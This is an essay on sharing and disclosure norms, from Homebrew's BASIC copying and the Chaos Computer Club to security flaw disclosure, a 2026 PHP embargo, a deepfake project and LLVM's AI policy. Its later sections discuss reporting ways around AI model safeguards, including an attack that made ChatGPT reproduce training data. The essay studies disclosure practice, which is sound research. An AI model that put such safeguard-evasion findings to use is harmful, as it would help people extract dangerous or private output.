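Altair owners could enter a program by flipping switches on the front panel, which took hours. Altair BASIC, written by Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff, let them type programs in a simple language instead. A paper tape of an unreleased version disappeared in June 1975 at a MITS demonstration in a Palo Alto hotel. Dan Sokol, a club member with access to a fast tape punch, made copies, and about 50 of them appeared in a cardboard box at a meeting.

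The journalist Steven Levy recounts in *Hackers* (1984) that tapes were free to anyone who would bring two copies to the next meeting and give them away. If everybody had done so with the first 50 tapes, there would have been 50 × 2^5, or 1,600, tapes to give away at the fifth meeting after that. Reiling (1975) reports in *After Six Months* that attendance that summer was only approaching 100, so most people cannot have followed the rule fully. Even so, under the rule, everyone who took a copy was expected to distribute more.

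The copying alone doesn't prove that people were following a norm. MITS first charged $500 for BASIC, or $75 to customers who also bought its unreliable memory boards. Many owners bought better boards from Robert Marsh, a club member, and copied BASIC. They may have done so because they thought hobbyists should share programs, or just to save $500.

*An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (Gates, 1976) is better evidence of a norm, although Gates was attacking it. He described the hobbyists' attitude as "Hardware must be paid for, but software is something to share", and called the practice theft. He wrote that fewer than 10 per cent of Altair owners had bought BASIC, that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour of work, and that nobody could afford to write good software without payment. The 10 per cent figure slightly exaggerates the copying, since some Altairs had too little memory to run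 BASIC. Gates didn't threaten to sue ordinary members. He asked people to pay, and wanted clubs to expel anyone who resold copies, which is an informal sanction. But he also told readers that nine in ten owners hadn't paid, and on Bicchieri's account, people who learn that most others aren't paying feel free to stop paying themselves.

The Homebrew Computer Club printed Gates's letter, and Robert Reiling, the newsletter's new editor, joked in the January 1976 issue that it was the only MITS "software" the newsletter had ever reproduced. A month later the club printed a reply from Mike Hayes, a hobbyist in Washington state, who told Gates that he had underpriced his product, had in effect given it away, and should find another way to sell it. Reiling thought this might be the predominant view among hobbyists.

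Charles Pack, a professional programmer who had paid for BASIC, also objected to copying it. He wrote in March that doing so was no different from stealing a stereo. In the same issue he published a program of his own for anyone to use, an 86-byte loader that let people enter code from a keyboard. He seems to have felt equally obliged to share his own work and to refrain from sharing other people's. These are separate norms, and a member could hold either without the other, though Gates had treated them as one attitude in his letter.

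The club took a careful middle position. Its library made no copies, but members could borrow from it and copy at home. French, who kept the library, told Noguchi that asking $500 for programs was absurd when a hobbyist's whole investment was $1,000 to $1,500, and that the law let people copy materials for their own use.

### What survived

Some hobbyists answered Gates by writing their own BASIC. In 1975, before his letter, the People's Computer Company, a non-profit group in Menlo Park, had begun promoting Tiny BASIC, a version of the language cut down to run in very little memory. The group planned three issues of a newsletter about it, but the response was so strong that the newsletter became a regular magazine, *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. The second issue carried the complete source code of a version from Texas, and the editors looked for more programs to place in the public domain. Tom Pittman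 sold a version for another chip at $5 and warned in the club newsletter that he would regard it as "an expensive experiment" if people pirated it heavily. Jim Warren, the magazine's editor, argued that nobody would steal software that was free, or so cheap that buying it was easier than copying it.

Much as Hayes had suggested, Gates began charging manufacturers a fixed fee, starting with $31,200 from MITS for Microsoft's next BASIC, so the company's income no longer depended on what hobbyists thought of copying. Felsenstein claimed in 2008 that the copying had even helped Microsoft, because it made the company's BASIC the standard that other manufacturers wanted. He may be right, but he was a hobbyist himself and may have been inclined to defend the copying.

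The lasting norm was to publish your own code so others could use and change it. Free-software licences later put this norm in writing as a right to use code for any purpose. Copying a company's product without permission never gained the same open approval, even at Homebrew, whose library left that decision to borrowers.

Business coexisted with sharing from the start and did not drive it out. The accelerator centre banned sales on its premises, so members traded in a supermarket car park and at a flea market in a school. Marsh sold memory chips to members and gave the club circuit boards to raffle. Several members founded computer companies, among them Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs of Apple, which advertised in 1976 that it would provide software free or at minimal cost. Unlike a company that sold only software, one that earned its money from hardware could easily afford to follow the sharing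 norm.

### Levy's list

Levy's book named this culture the hacker ethic. By "hackers" he meant people who loved exploring computers, beginning with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. He listed six principles: access to computers should be unlimited; all information should be free; people should mistrust authority and promote decentralization; hackers should judge each other by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position; people can make art and beautiful things with computers; and computers can improve people's lives.

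According to Levy, people at MIT silently agreed on this code without debating it or writing it down. Many norms work this way, but it means that Levy had to choose the words. His last two principles are opinions about computers rather than norms, since nobody could break them. As for the other four, the Homebrew newsletters, which predate his book, support the enthusiasm for access and much of the sharing. They don't support "all information should be free" as a shared rule, since Pack and Pittman plainly rejected it. They also show little mistrust of authority in a club that met by permission of a large laboratory's management.

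The media historian Fred Turner describes in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) how Stewart Brand and some colleagues took up Levy's idea and invited hackers from all three generations in Levy's book to a conference near San Francisco in November 1984. About 150 people came. Turner argues that the event helped people with quite different histories see themselves as one group. They still disagreed about the ethic. Robert Woodhead, who wrote computer games, said he would give his tools to anybody but would not let anyone alter his finished game.

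So Levy described a real habit of sharing in a few places, and his list let people elsewhere adopt it. The clearest case is in Germany.

### The Chaos Computer Club's two additions

The historian Erdogan (2021), in *Avantgarde der Computernutzung*, traces the Chaos Computer Club back to 1981 and notes that people still regard it as an authority on data protection. The club earned this reputation by breaking into computer systems. Röhr (2013), in *Ursprünge und Entwicklung des Chaos Computer Clubs in den 1980er Jahren*, recounts how two members, Wau Holland and Steffen Wernéry, targeted Btx, an online service run by the West German post office, in November 1984. Their program used a Hamburg savings bank's login to call up the club's own paid page every three seconds overnight, at 9.97 marks a time, and ran up more than 134,000 marks in charges. They told the press on the Monday, in the office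 of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, and the post office fixed some of the flaws they had found.

A few months later, the club discovered that anyone who knew the name and birth date of a resident of Biel, in Switzerland, could find out which nuclear shelter the authorities had assigned to that person. To show that this personal data needed protection, the club looked up the shelters of about 60 strangers there and wrote to tell them.

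The Chaos Computer Club's *Hacker Ethics* reproduces Levy's six principles almost word for word, credits him, and adds two of its own: "Don't litter other people's data" and "Make public data available, protect private data". The club dates both to the 1980s. According to the club, some people from the hacker scene had the idea of offering their know-how to the KGB, which led to intense discussions. Members also increasingly came to see break-ins as counterproductive. The club added the last principle to protect individuals' privacy and strengthen the freedom of information that concerns the public.

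Judging by other records, the rule against littering probably circulated before the scandal broke, and the privacy rule probably joined the list around the end of the decade. According to *The KGB Hack*, a talk at the club's 2019 congress, 36C3, a German magazine reported on the case in April 1988, but the arrests and the rush of reporters to the club came in March 1989. Wieckmann's 1988 collection, *Das Chaos Computer Buch*, already includes the littering rule alongside five of Levy's six principles. The list has no rule about private data, although the same chapter calls personal data the Achilles heel of free information.

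A contributor to Wieckmann's collection describes learning his first rules from a friend who called himself Gandalf. Gandalf showed him how to get into a computer in Japan through its guest account, and explained that he could now read, change or delete anything on it. He then told him sternly not to delete anything he hadn't made, not to litter in other people's data, and not to tell anyone about this unless he could answer for it. If the newcomer ignored these rules, they would no longer be friends, and he would never again hear what was really happening on the networks. The episode is a good example of the learning on the job that Lave and Wenger describe. The threat was serious because a beginner could hardly pick up such knowledge anywhere else.

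That same night another intruder, Zombie, locked everyone out, including the computer's rightful users. Gandalf and a friend got back in the next morning and tidied up so that the owners wouldn't notice. Gandalf complained that with a few more people like Zombie around, hackers could no longer look about undisturbed. The rule against littering protected the hackers' access at least as much as the owners' data. This probably made the rule easier to keep, but a spy could copy files and sell them without breaking it. In DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008), the club's spokeswoman Constanze Kurz called the KGB hack "an absolute transgression", a judgement that the littering rule alone would not support.

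Some on the left thought the club's public-spirited break-ins did another kind of harm. A group called Schwarz & Weiß complained in a newspaper in 1985 that the club had merely helped the post office close gaps in Btx, making the system more acceptable without ever asking whether such systems should exist. A similar argument could apply to AI hobbyists if testing models before posting them makes it respectable to post models that nobody should release.

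### How far the comparison with AI hobbyists goes

Historians of Homebrew depend heavily on its organisers. The Computer History Museum's *Homebrew Computer Club newsletters* describes the newsletters, which enthusiasts edited, as the only extensive records from the time. People who came once, felt lost and stayed away left few records. Even the size of the first meeting is uncertain, since Noguchi gives 22 people and Moore gives 32. Later recollections come largely from members who did well, and the subtitle of Levy's book calls its subjects "heroes". At least ten other hobbyist clubs existed in the United States by February 1976. Without equally good records from them, nobody can tell whether Homebrew's routines produced the sharing or whether any group of people with half-built computers would have shared in the same way.

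The comparison holds best for how members learn the norm. A chat server for people who modify models can also have a place for requests, public thanks for uploads and a newcomer's first small contribution, and members would learn to share from these for the same reasons as in 1975. They could learn to test as well, if they thanked each other for it. The distinction between Pack's two norms also applies, but AI hobbyists face less of a conflict than Altair owners did, because the company that made an open-weight model has usually given them permission to copy it.

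The comparison with AI development fails because sharing in these clubs risked little harm. A mistake in Pack's loader would have wasted someone's evening. The worst harm anyone blamed on Homebrew was unpaid royalties, and those who were owed them could write in to complain. Members rarely had to choose between sharing something and keeping a stranger safe, so we can't infer from their records how they would have chosen.

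The Chaos Computer Club's members faced that choice and wrote limits into their ethic, although they seem to have added one only after several years and a spy scandal. Disputes over whether to publish security flaws raise the same choice again. But the club also had easier conditions than AI hobbyists do. Wieckmann's contributor uses a story about MIT students to argue that openness is safe. The students all learned of a command that shut down the computer they shared, and a few tried it, found they had locked themselves out too, and stopped. But somebody who posts a dangerous model loses nothing when a stranger misuses it. Gandalf could threaten to cut a newcomer off, but a hobbyist who has already downloaded a model's weights may need nothing more from anyone. Gandalf could also repair Zombie's damage the next morning, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

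## How security researchers settled on rules for disclosing flaws

Information about a flaw in widely used software can help people protect themselves or help someone attack them. The Chaos Computer Club had such information about Btx in 1984 and took it to the press. Security researchers are a loose community, working for many employers or for none, but most of them now practise coordinated disclosure, which means warning the software's maker before the public. They settled on this practice after some twenty years of quarrels, many of them on public mailing lists.

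### Secrecy and its critics

After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted the internet in 1988, the US government funded an emergency centre, CERT, which took calls about break-ins around the clock. Dan Farmer, one of its first employees, said in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) that bugs and break-ins were "not discussed in polite company" at the time. CERT passed reports of flaws to vendors and usually said nothing publicly until they had a fix. That could take months, because customers who didn't know about a flaw didn't complain about it.

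In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers described flaws in detail and sometimes attached programs that exploited them. People called this *full disclosure*, which means publishing everything you know about a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists.

Supporters of full disclosure argued that intruders often knew about a flaw already, so secrecy mainly kept it from the people at risk. An administrator who read about it could at least switch off the affected service, and publicity embarrassed vendors who had ignored private reports. Opponents replied that detailed posts helped would-be intruders, most of whom couldn't find flaws on their own. Scott Culp of Microsoft argued this in a 2001 essay that called full disclosure "information anarchy". His argument had merit despite Microsoft's obvious interest in silence, because even an available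 fix protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of 15 months.

### The row over SATAN

In December 1993 Farmer and a Dutch programmer, Wietse Venema, posted a paper on how to secure a site by breaking into it. They mentioned that they were writing a program to automate the search for weaknesses. The program, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), examined the computers on a network from outside, listed the problems it found and included a tutorial on fixing each one.

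Farmer and Venema planned to release their program SATAN in stages. According to *Summary* (Dietz, 1995), a collection of replies from a mailing list, selected expert sites would get it on 24 February 1995, selected major sites on 15 March, and everyone on 5 April. OpenAI tried a staged release 24 years later with its language model GPT-2. SATAN reported weaknesses without exploiting them. Farmer and Venema also had more intrusive tools, but said they did not intend to give those away to the world.

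That did not satisfy their critics. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quotes a trade newspaper that compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", and a prominent internet figure who said Farmer ought to be shot. *Call Me Irresponsible*, an editorial in Dr. Dobb's Journal, referred to the charge in its title. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, objected too. Farmer told Farrow that a vice president and some lawyers told him to either release SATAN only to the company's customers, make it a company product, drop it or leave. He left. The company could not stop the release anyway, because the program's home site was at a Dutch university and seven other sites carried copies, including one at NASA.

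The two sides disagreed mainly about how much SATAN added to what intruders could already do. Every flaw on its list was public, but Brown points out that the information was hard to find and collate, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. Venema answered that intruders had far more capable tools. Christopher Klaus, who had written a similar scanner, added that his had been on the internet for two years and that early copies of SATAN were already circulating underground.

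"Fortunately, the Internet survived," Farmer said later. Its survival is weak evidence that the release was harmless, since nobody counted the break-ins that SATAN made easier. But the predicted catastrophe didn't happen, and administrators came to use scanners like it routinely, so critics of the next tool had a harder case to make. As with the shuttle's safe flights, a community can infer too much from a release like this one.

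### A policy that bound one person

By 2000, vendors were complaining that researchers who posted flaws had never given them a chance, or had broken an "unwritten" standard about advance notice. Rain Forest Puppy, a well-known hacker and consultant in Chicago, decided to write a standard down. Dark Reading's *coordinated disclosure bug bounties help speed patches* identifies him as Jeff Forristal. In June 2000, he told Bugtraq in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) that he would follow the policy himself but did not mean to push it onto the community, and that anybody who liked it could use or change it.

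The second version followed in October, after more than 400 suggestions. Under rain forest puppy's (2000) *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, a finder emails the maintainer, who has five working days to reply and must then report progress at least every five working days. A maintainer who goes silent can expect the finder to publish, but one who cooperates should get whatever time the fix reasonably needs. In return for waiting, the finder receives public credit, and a maintainer who withholds it may get no advance notice next time. The policy strongly discourages payment, which could look like extortion.

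The policy spread although its author had no power over anyone. Zetter (2001) describes it as a guideline for other bug hunters. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, says that much of a draft standard for "responsible disclosure" was based on it, with matching duties added for vendors. Arnold (2003), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Debate*, thought people would only take part in such a scheme if it was easy and gave due credit, and that RFPolicy went a long way towards both. It was easy because a finder could paste a prepared paragraph with a link into the first email. From then on, both sides knew what to expect of each other, and in Bicchieri's terms a norm depends on such expectations.

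Less than six months after its announcement, RFPolicy was turning from rain forest puppy's personal promise into a norm, somewhat against his wishes. Some subscribers wanted to hold others to it. In November 2000 one of them conceded that nothing forced a researcher called Georgi to follow the policy, but asked why he didn't, since it was so sound. Rain forest puppy (2000), in *submission*, replied that there were equally good reasons not to use a policy, and that he hoped people would ostracize only him for ignoring this one.

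### Does publication speed up fixes?

Both sides of the argument made claims about how vendors behave, and economists could check some of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at a given moment, if it had not already done so, by 137 per cent. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and severe flaws got patches sooner. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), puts the increase at nearly two and a half times.

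Suppose a vendor who hears about a flaw privately has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day. Publishing the flaw would raise that chance to 2.37 per cent. The chance of a patch within 30 days would rise from 26 to 51 per cent, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 42.

But anyone can attack during those 42 days. If there are *a* attacks a day while the flaw is secret and *b* a day once it is public, an average of 100*a* attacks occur before the patch arrives under secrecy, and 42*b* under immediate publication. Publication therefore reduces attacks only if *b* is less than about 2.4 times *a*. That may be true of a flaw that intruders already use widely. If nobody else knows about the flaw, *a* is zero and publication can only add attacks. The calculation leaves out the fact that warned administrators can take precautions, which favours publication, and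 that some users never install the patch, which favours secrecy.

The estimate has weaknesses. Finders chose which flaws to publish, and these may have differed from the ones they kept private. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the raw figures for 2001 to 2003 and got a curve that contradicts the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. This could happen if finders tended to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but not for differences that nobody recorded. Also, from October 2000 CERT told vendors that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days. Many vendors with "secret" flaws therefore expected publicity soon, and might have fixed them even more slowly if they had expected none.

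### The 90-day deadline

Under RFPolicy, a vendor could postpone a fix almost indefinitely by sending an update every five days. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's own products and other companies', and gave every vendor 90 days to fix a reported flaw. When the time ran out, the team's public bug tracker released the report automatically.

Microsoft objected in January 2015, when Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response, complained that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha". Google relaxed its policy the next month. Deadlines would no longer expire on weekends or holidays, and vendors with a fix on the way would get a grace period of up to 14 days. Google kept the 90-day deadline, and reported that vendors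 had met it for 85 per cent of 154 flaws, and for 95 per cent of those filed since October 2014.

These figures come from Google and have no comparison group, but they do show that most vendors could meet the deadline, which made it harder for the rest to call it unreasonable. Anybody could check the dates on the tracker, and Google applied the same limit to its own products. It also helped that vendors could hardly intimidate Google the way they could a lone researcher. Project Zero is a company team with a written policy, so we can learn little about informal norms from its own compliance. But many researchers outside Google also adopted 90 days as the normal period to wait, and they did so informally.

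### PHP, October 2026

Waiting is safe only if few other people are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI has made that assumption much weaker, as the maintainers of PHP, an open-source programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, discovered in 2026.

In 2024 an outside audit found one of two serious flaws in PHP. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), nobody then knew how an attacker could use it to run code on a server. PHP's small security team, which works by consensus, could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that the danger was real. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in a programme that OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes. Two more reports, from the security firm Wiz and from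 OpenAI, arrived by 18 September.

The team then made the fix its top priority, and everyone involved agreed to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a joint release. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they wanted secrecy because current models can quickly turn a newly found flaw into an attack. But close to 100 vendors had to prepare updates. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent.

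On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a distributor of ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his team found the same problem that night with a frontier AI model and a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Moussouris (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Rain Forest Puppy had warned in 2000 that announcing a flaw without its details was futile, because other researchers would then find it.

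On 20 October the flaws' official identifiers leaked. PHP announced that it would release the fix a day early, and half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack. At 07:41 UTC the next morning, more than six hours before the new release time, Chainguard published builds that contained the fix. Attackers could study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it.

Lorenc said that other vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that the guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the patches, which fits either account because the attempt may have failed. Barnes sided with the Foundation,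 arguing that someone is always probing, so ending embargoes when probing starts would amount to having none. Lorenc apologized for the stress he had caused but stood by his decision. The norm evidently still mattered to both sides, since Lorenc defended himself by claiming he had followed it, and the Foundation punished him in the usual informal way, by naming his company in public.

By the end of the month, the worst seemed not to have happened. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Owners had taken hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, so it is hard to say how much the embargo helped.

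Moussouris compares the PHP case with the 2008 disclosure of a flaw in the internet's address system, which she helped coordinate. Dan Kaminsky, who found that flaw, begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public, and the details were not published until 13 days after the patches shipped. She thinks the research community is now too large for such a request to work, and expects many more cases like PHP as people use AI to audit the same basic code.

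A shorter deadline would leave less time for a leak or a second discovery. But PHP's maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to the release, and they probably could not have done it safely in 30. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage procedure, proposed by OpenAI, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That could reduce the number of people who know, but it would not stop an outsider with a good model and a hunch from finding the same flaw. The PHP case also makes a newer Project Zero practice look riskier. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, within a week of each report, which product had a flaw, without giving technical details, so that distributors could prepare.

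### When the product is a model

PHP's maintainers could repair PHP, and the maintainers of much of the software around AI models can also ship updates. This software includes agent programs such as OpenClaw, whose users trade security advice. A company can also change a model that it runs on its own servers. But once people have downloaded a model, its maker can only publish a better version and hope that they switch. The owner of an unpatched website has a reason to update because they are the likely victim of an attack, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime has a reason to keep the old copy.

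Some harmful capabilities cannot be patched. A model that can explain how to make a poison learned to do so in training, and adding a refusal afterwards leaves the knowledge in place. Publishing such a discovery would put pressure on the maker without giving anyone a way to protect themselves. This weakens an argument that supporters of open models borrow from the history of tools like SATAN. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency's view that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, and treats open AI models as a natural extension of that debate. But SATAN came with a tutorial on fixing every problem it found. The argument is strong for an open model that finds bugs in code, but much weaker for one that helps with poisons.

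Someone who finds a flaw also needs someone to report it to. PHP has a foundation with a security team, but a safety-modified model may have no obvious contact. One company may have trained the original model, an unconnected person may have retrained it, and a third may have merged the result with another model. Whoever posted it may have used a throwaway account.

When a 90-day disclosure deadline expires, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model's maker has fixed the reported flaw. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, and other people can test it, but models respond differently to the same request on different tries. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to rule out, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a flaw that still appears once in every 100 attempts. Even then, the maker may have blocked only the exact wording in the report.

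Of the incentives that shaped disclosure in security, reputation carries over best to AI. Researchers who find flaws in AI systems want credit as much as bug hunters did in 2000, and François and colleagues note that where regulation is unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason for developers to take safety measures at all. But on a site where people admire models that refuse nothing, someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards earns more praise for posting it publicly than for reporting it privately.

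Some AI researchers have followed the security norm anyway. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also warned that blocking their attack would not remove what the model had memorized.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other experts in software security, machine learning and law, proposes a general system for reporting flaws. It includes a standard report form and rules of conduct for the people who look for flaws. Companies would open reporting programmes that cover more than security, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected, because an attack that works on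 one company's model often works on others. This would help with the problem of whom to tell, but would do less about weights that people have already downloaded.

Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard promise that its customers can use to give good-faith AI research legal protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders to look for ways round their models' safeguards. But OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating its protections against biological misuse required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they found. Secrecy is reasonable when a full repair may be impossible. However, the agreement also prevents participants from publishing if the company does nothing, and the prospect of publication gave vendors a reason to answer Rain Forest Puppy's emails.

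## Interviews and field studies in open-source projects

The arguments about SATAN took place on mailing lists that anyone can still read. But most developers never write down why they added or omitted a safeguard, so researchers have to ask them. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed members of a project that made free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's.

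### A project with a public stand on misuse

The project began when its founder copied a face-swapping program that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires any version they pass on to carry the same terms. The project ran a chat server and a forum, with more than 500 users often online at once. In a public statement, the leaders welcomed art, political commentary and learning about AI, and refused to support uses such as pornography made without consent. A 2019 study had classed 96 per cent of online deepfakes as non-consensual pornography.

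Widder interviewed eleven members, including developers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users, and watched the chat rooms and the work on GitHub. All the interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the typical interview took about an hour.

Eleven interviews are enough to find the common arguments in a community. If one member in five holds a view, eleven randomly chosen members have about a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^11) of including at least one who holds it. For a view held by one in twenty, the chance is only 43 per cent. But eleven interviews are too few to estimate how common a view is with much precision. If six of eleven random members agreed with something, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent.

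These members weren't a random sample either. Widder and colleagues picked the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and a leader posted the invitation to take part. Someone who used the program for pornography would probably have kept quiet, although the study records the view that making such videos without consent is acceptable if nobody else sees them. The interviews therefore show how people reason in a community that takes misuse seriously, but not how common that reasoning is among developers or how members act when they aren't being interviewed.

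### Why the leaders added no technical limits

The leaders had discussed a filter that would reject pornographic images and a watermark that would identify fakes. They decided against such restrictions, and members gave several reasons.

One was the licence. The GPL protects the right to run a program for any purpose, which the free-software movement calls "Freedom 0". A leader said that people were free to use the software and "we can't do anything about that". Another member said of the GPL, "There is no takesies-backsies." He was right in practice, since changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But the leaders had chosen the GPL themselves, including the one who lamented his lack of control. The GPL also allows a project to put a filter in its own version, though others may remove it. So the licence explains why the leaders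 could not forbid a use, but not why they did nothing in the code to make it harder.

Widder and colleagues found that members treated Freedom 0 as an unquestioned default, so it seems to have worked as a norm as well as a legal term. Some members felt that imposing restrictions would amount to invading people's computers. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" because fewer people would help.

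A leader also predicted that a filter would backfire, because somebody would fork the code and users would move to a version without ethical guidelines or moderators. Another member disagreed, saying he thought most people who wanted such pornography cared only about the result, and that a filter would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers.

The disagreement depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a share *g* of would-be abusers give up because of the filter, and the rest move to a fork, where each does (1 + *k*) times as much harm as before because nobody discourages them. The filter reduces total harm if (1 − *g*)(1 + *k*) is less than 1. If moving to the fork makes each abuser 25 per cent more harmful, the filter helps as long as more than a fifth of them give up. *k* may well be small, because the moderators had little influence over abusers to begin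 with. One leader admitted that people who use the software this way don't tell the project about it. The calculation leaves out the leader's best point, that harmless users might follow the crowd to the fork and pick up worse habits there.

Many members also thought that deepfakes were inevitable. The original program was widely available online, rival projects existed, and one leader said that people who had probably used his software to try to influence an election would otherwise have used something else. Withdrawing one project would not have removed the technique. But the leaders were also proud of bringing a difficult technique to people without academic training. The project deserved credit for that only if it enabled people to make deepfakes who otherwise couldn't have, and those people presumably included some abusers.

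The comparison of the software to a neutral tool has a similar problem. One contributor said you can't blame the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and others compared the program to Photoshop. But some members also took comfort in how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake, which they thought kept bad actors away. They were admitting that design affects use, while the leaders were working to make the results more realistic.

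Some members even argued that more deepfakes would make the world safer by teaching people not to believe every video. That might make fake news less effective, but it would do little for a woman in a pornographic deepfake, who can be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Refusing to help

The project did enforce one norm, which prohibited discussing pornographic content on its chat server. Anyone who did so faced an immediate ban, and leaders described banning people who asked for help with such content. One leader did not object to pornography itself but supported the blanket rule because he could not tell whether the person in the pictures had consented. He said it might be a man's wife or the neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

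This norm was compatible with Freedom 0, because the licence entitled people to the code but not to anyone's time. Refusing help was also a real penalty, since the program took a lot of manual work to set up. Gandalf had made much the same threat to his newcomer in the 1980s.

However, the norm applied only on the forum. One leader sometimes saw in the software's crash logs that somebody had been making pornography, but he tried not to read that part. The logs helped him improve the program, and he told Widder "you could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" such uses. So he would ban users who asked for help with pornography, but not those whose crash logs showed they were making it. Judging the norm by the bans alone would therefore overstate how strict it was.

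Outsiders had pushed the project towards this norm. After the media linked the software to pornography, Google removed the project from its search results, GitHub put the project's page behind a login wall, and Discord, which hosted the chat, banned some members. A leader said the public statements were a response to this pressure. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the wall, and worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads.

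Members also gave moral reasons, especially about consent, and one leader recalled that the statement had come from spontaneous agreement. It is impossible to tell from the interviews whether members acted from conviction or under pressure, because people who have just rescued their project's reputation have every reason to stress their conviction. One comparison suggests pressure. The leaders said that a rival project linked to a pornography site from its GitHub page, had not faced the same restrictions and had not made the same effort. But the leaders were annoyed competitors, and the rival may have attracted different people. Reputation clearly mattered to at least one leader, who said he would not feel particularly bad if somebody misused the software, but would mind if the result went viral with the project's name on it.

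### Faulty code and harmful use

Widder and colleagues use the case to distinguish two sources of harm. *Implementation harms* come from faults in the code, the algorithm or the data, and developers can fix them without changing what the software is for. One member recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source face-swapping app. In an open project, other developers could have found it and traced it to whoever added it. *Use harms* occur when somebody does harm with software that works as its developers intended, so better code doesn't prevent them and may make them worse.

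The distinction is one of degree, since a program's design makes some uses easier than others, but it helps predict which safety norms an open-source community can maintain. Reviewers can reject careless code, but they can't see what strangers do with the finished program. An open-source project also has no contract to cancel, which is a company's usual remedy. Google, for example, decided not to renew a contract to supply AI to the US military after its employees objected.

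The rules projects are now writing for AI-generated code fall between the two cases. Reviewers can see the code but often can't tell how the contributor produced it or whether a person has read it.

### LLVM asks for a human in the loop

LLVM is an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Much of the world's software depends on it. *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities* (Savva, 2026), a master's thesis, follows the project's argument over AI-written code through 195 replies posted in four forum threads between May 2024 and February 2026.

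The leader who steered the discussion first proposed a liberal policy that let contributors use AI as they liked but held them responsible for whatever they submitted. Other members replied that reviewers' attention was the project's scarcest resource, and that reviewers had no realistic way to check whether a contributor had written the code. Some experienced members wanted to ban AI-written code entirely. A computer enthusiast with no programming experience, who relied on AI to contribute, asked whether such contributors were "more of a burden" or could bring value. Most of the leaders eventually agreed on requiring a "human in the loop", and the project's council accepted the proposal.

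LLVM's current policy requires contributors to read and review everything a language model has generated before asking anyone else to look at it. They must label contributions that contain substantial amounts of generated material and be able to answer questions about their work. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. A maintainer who thinks someone has broken the policy pastes in a standard reply asking for justification, and moderators can lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve the work.

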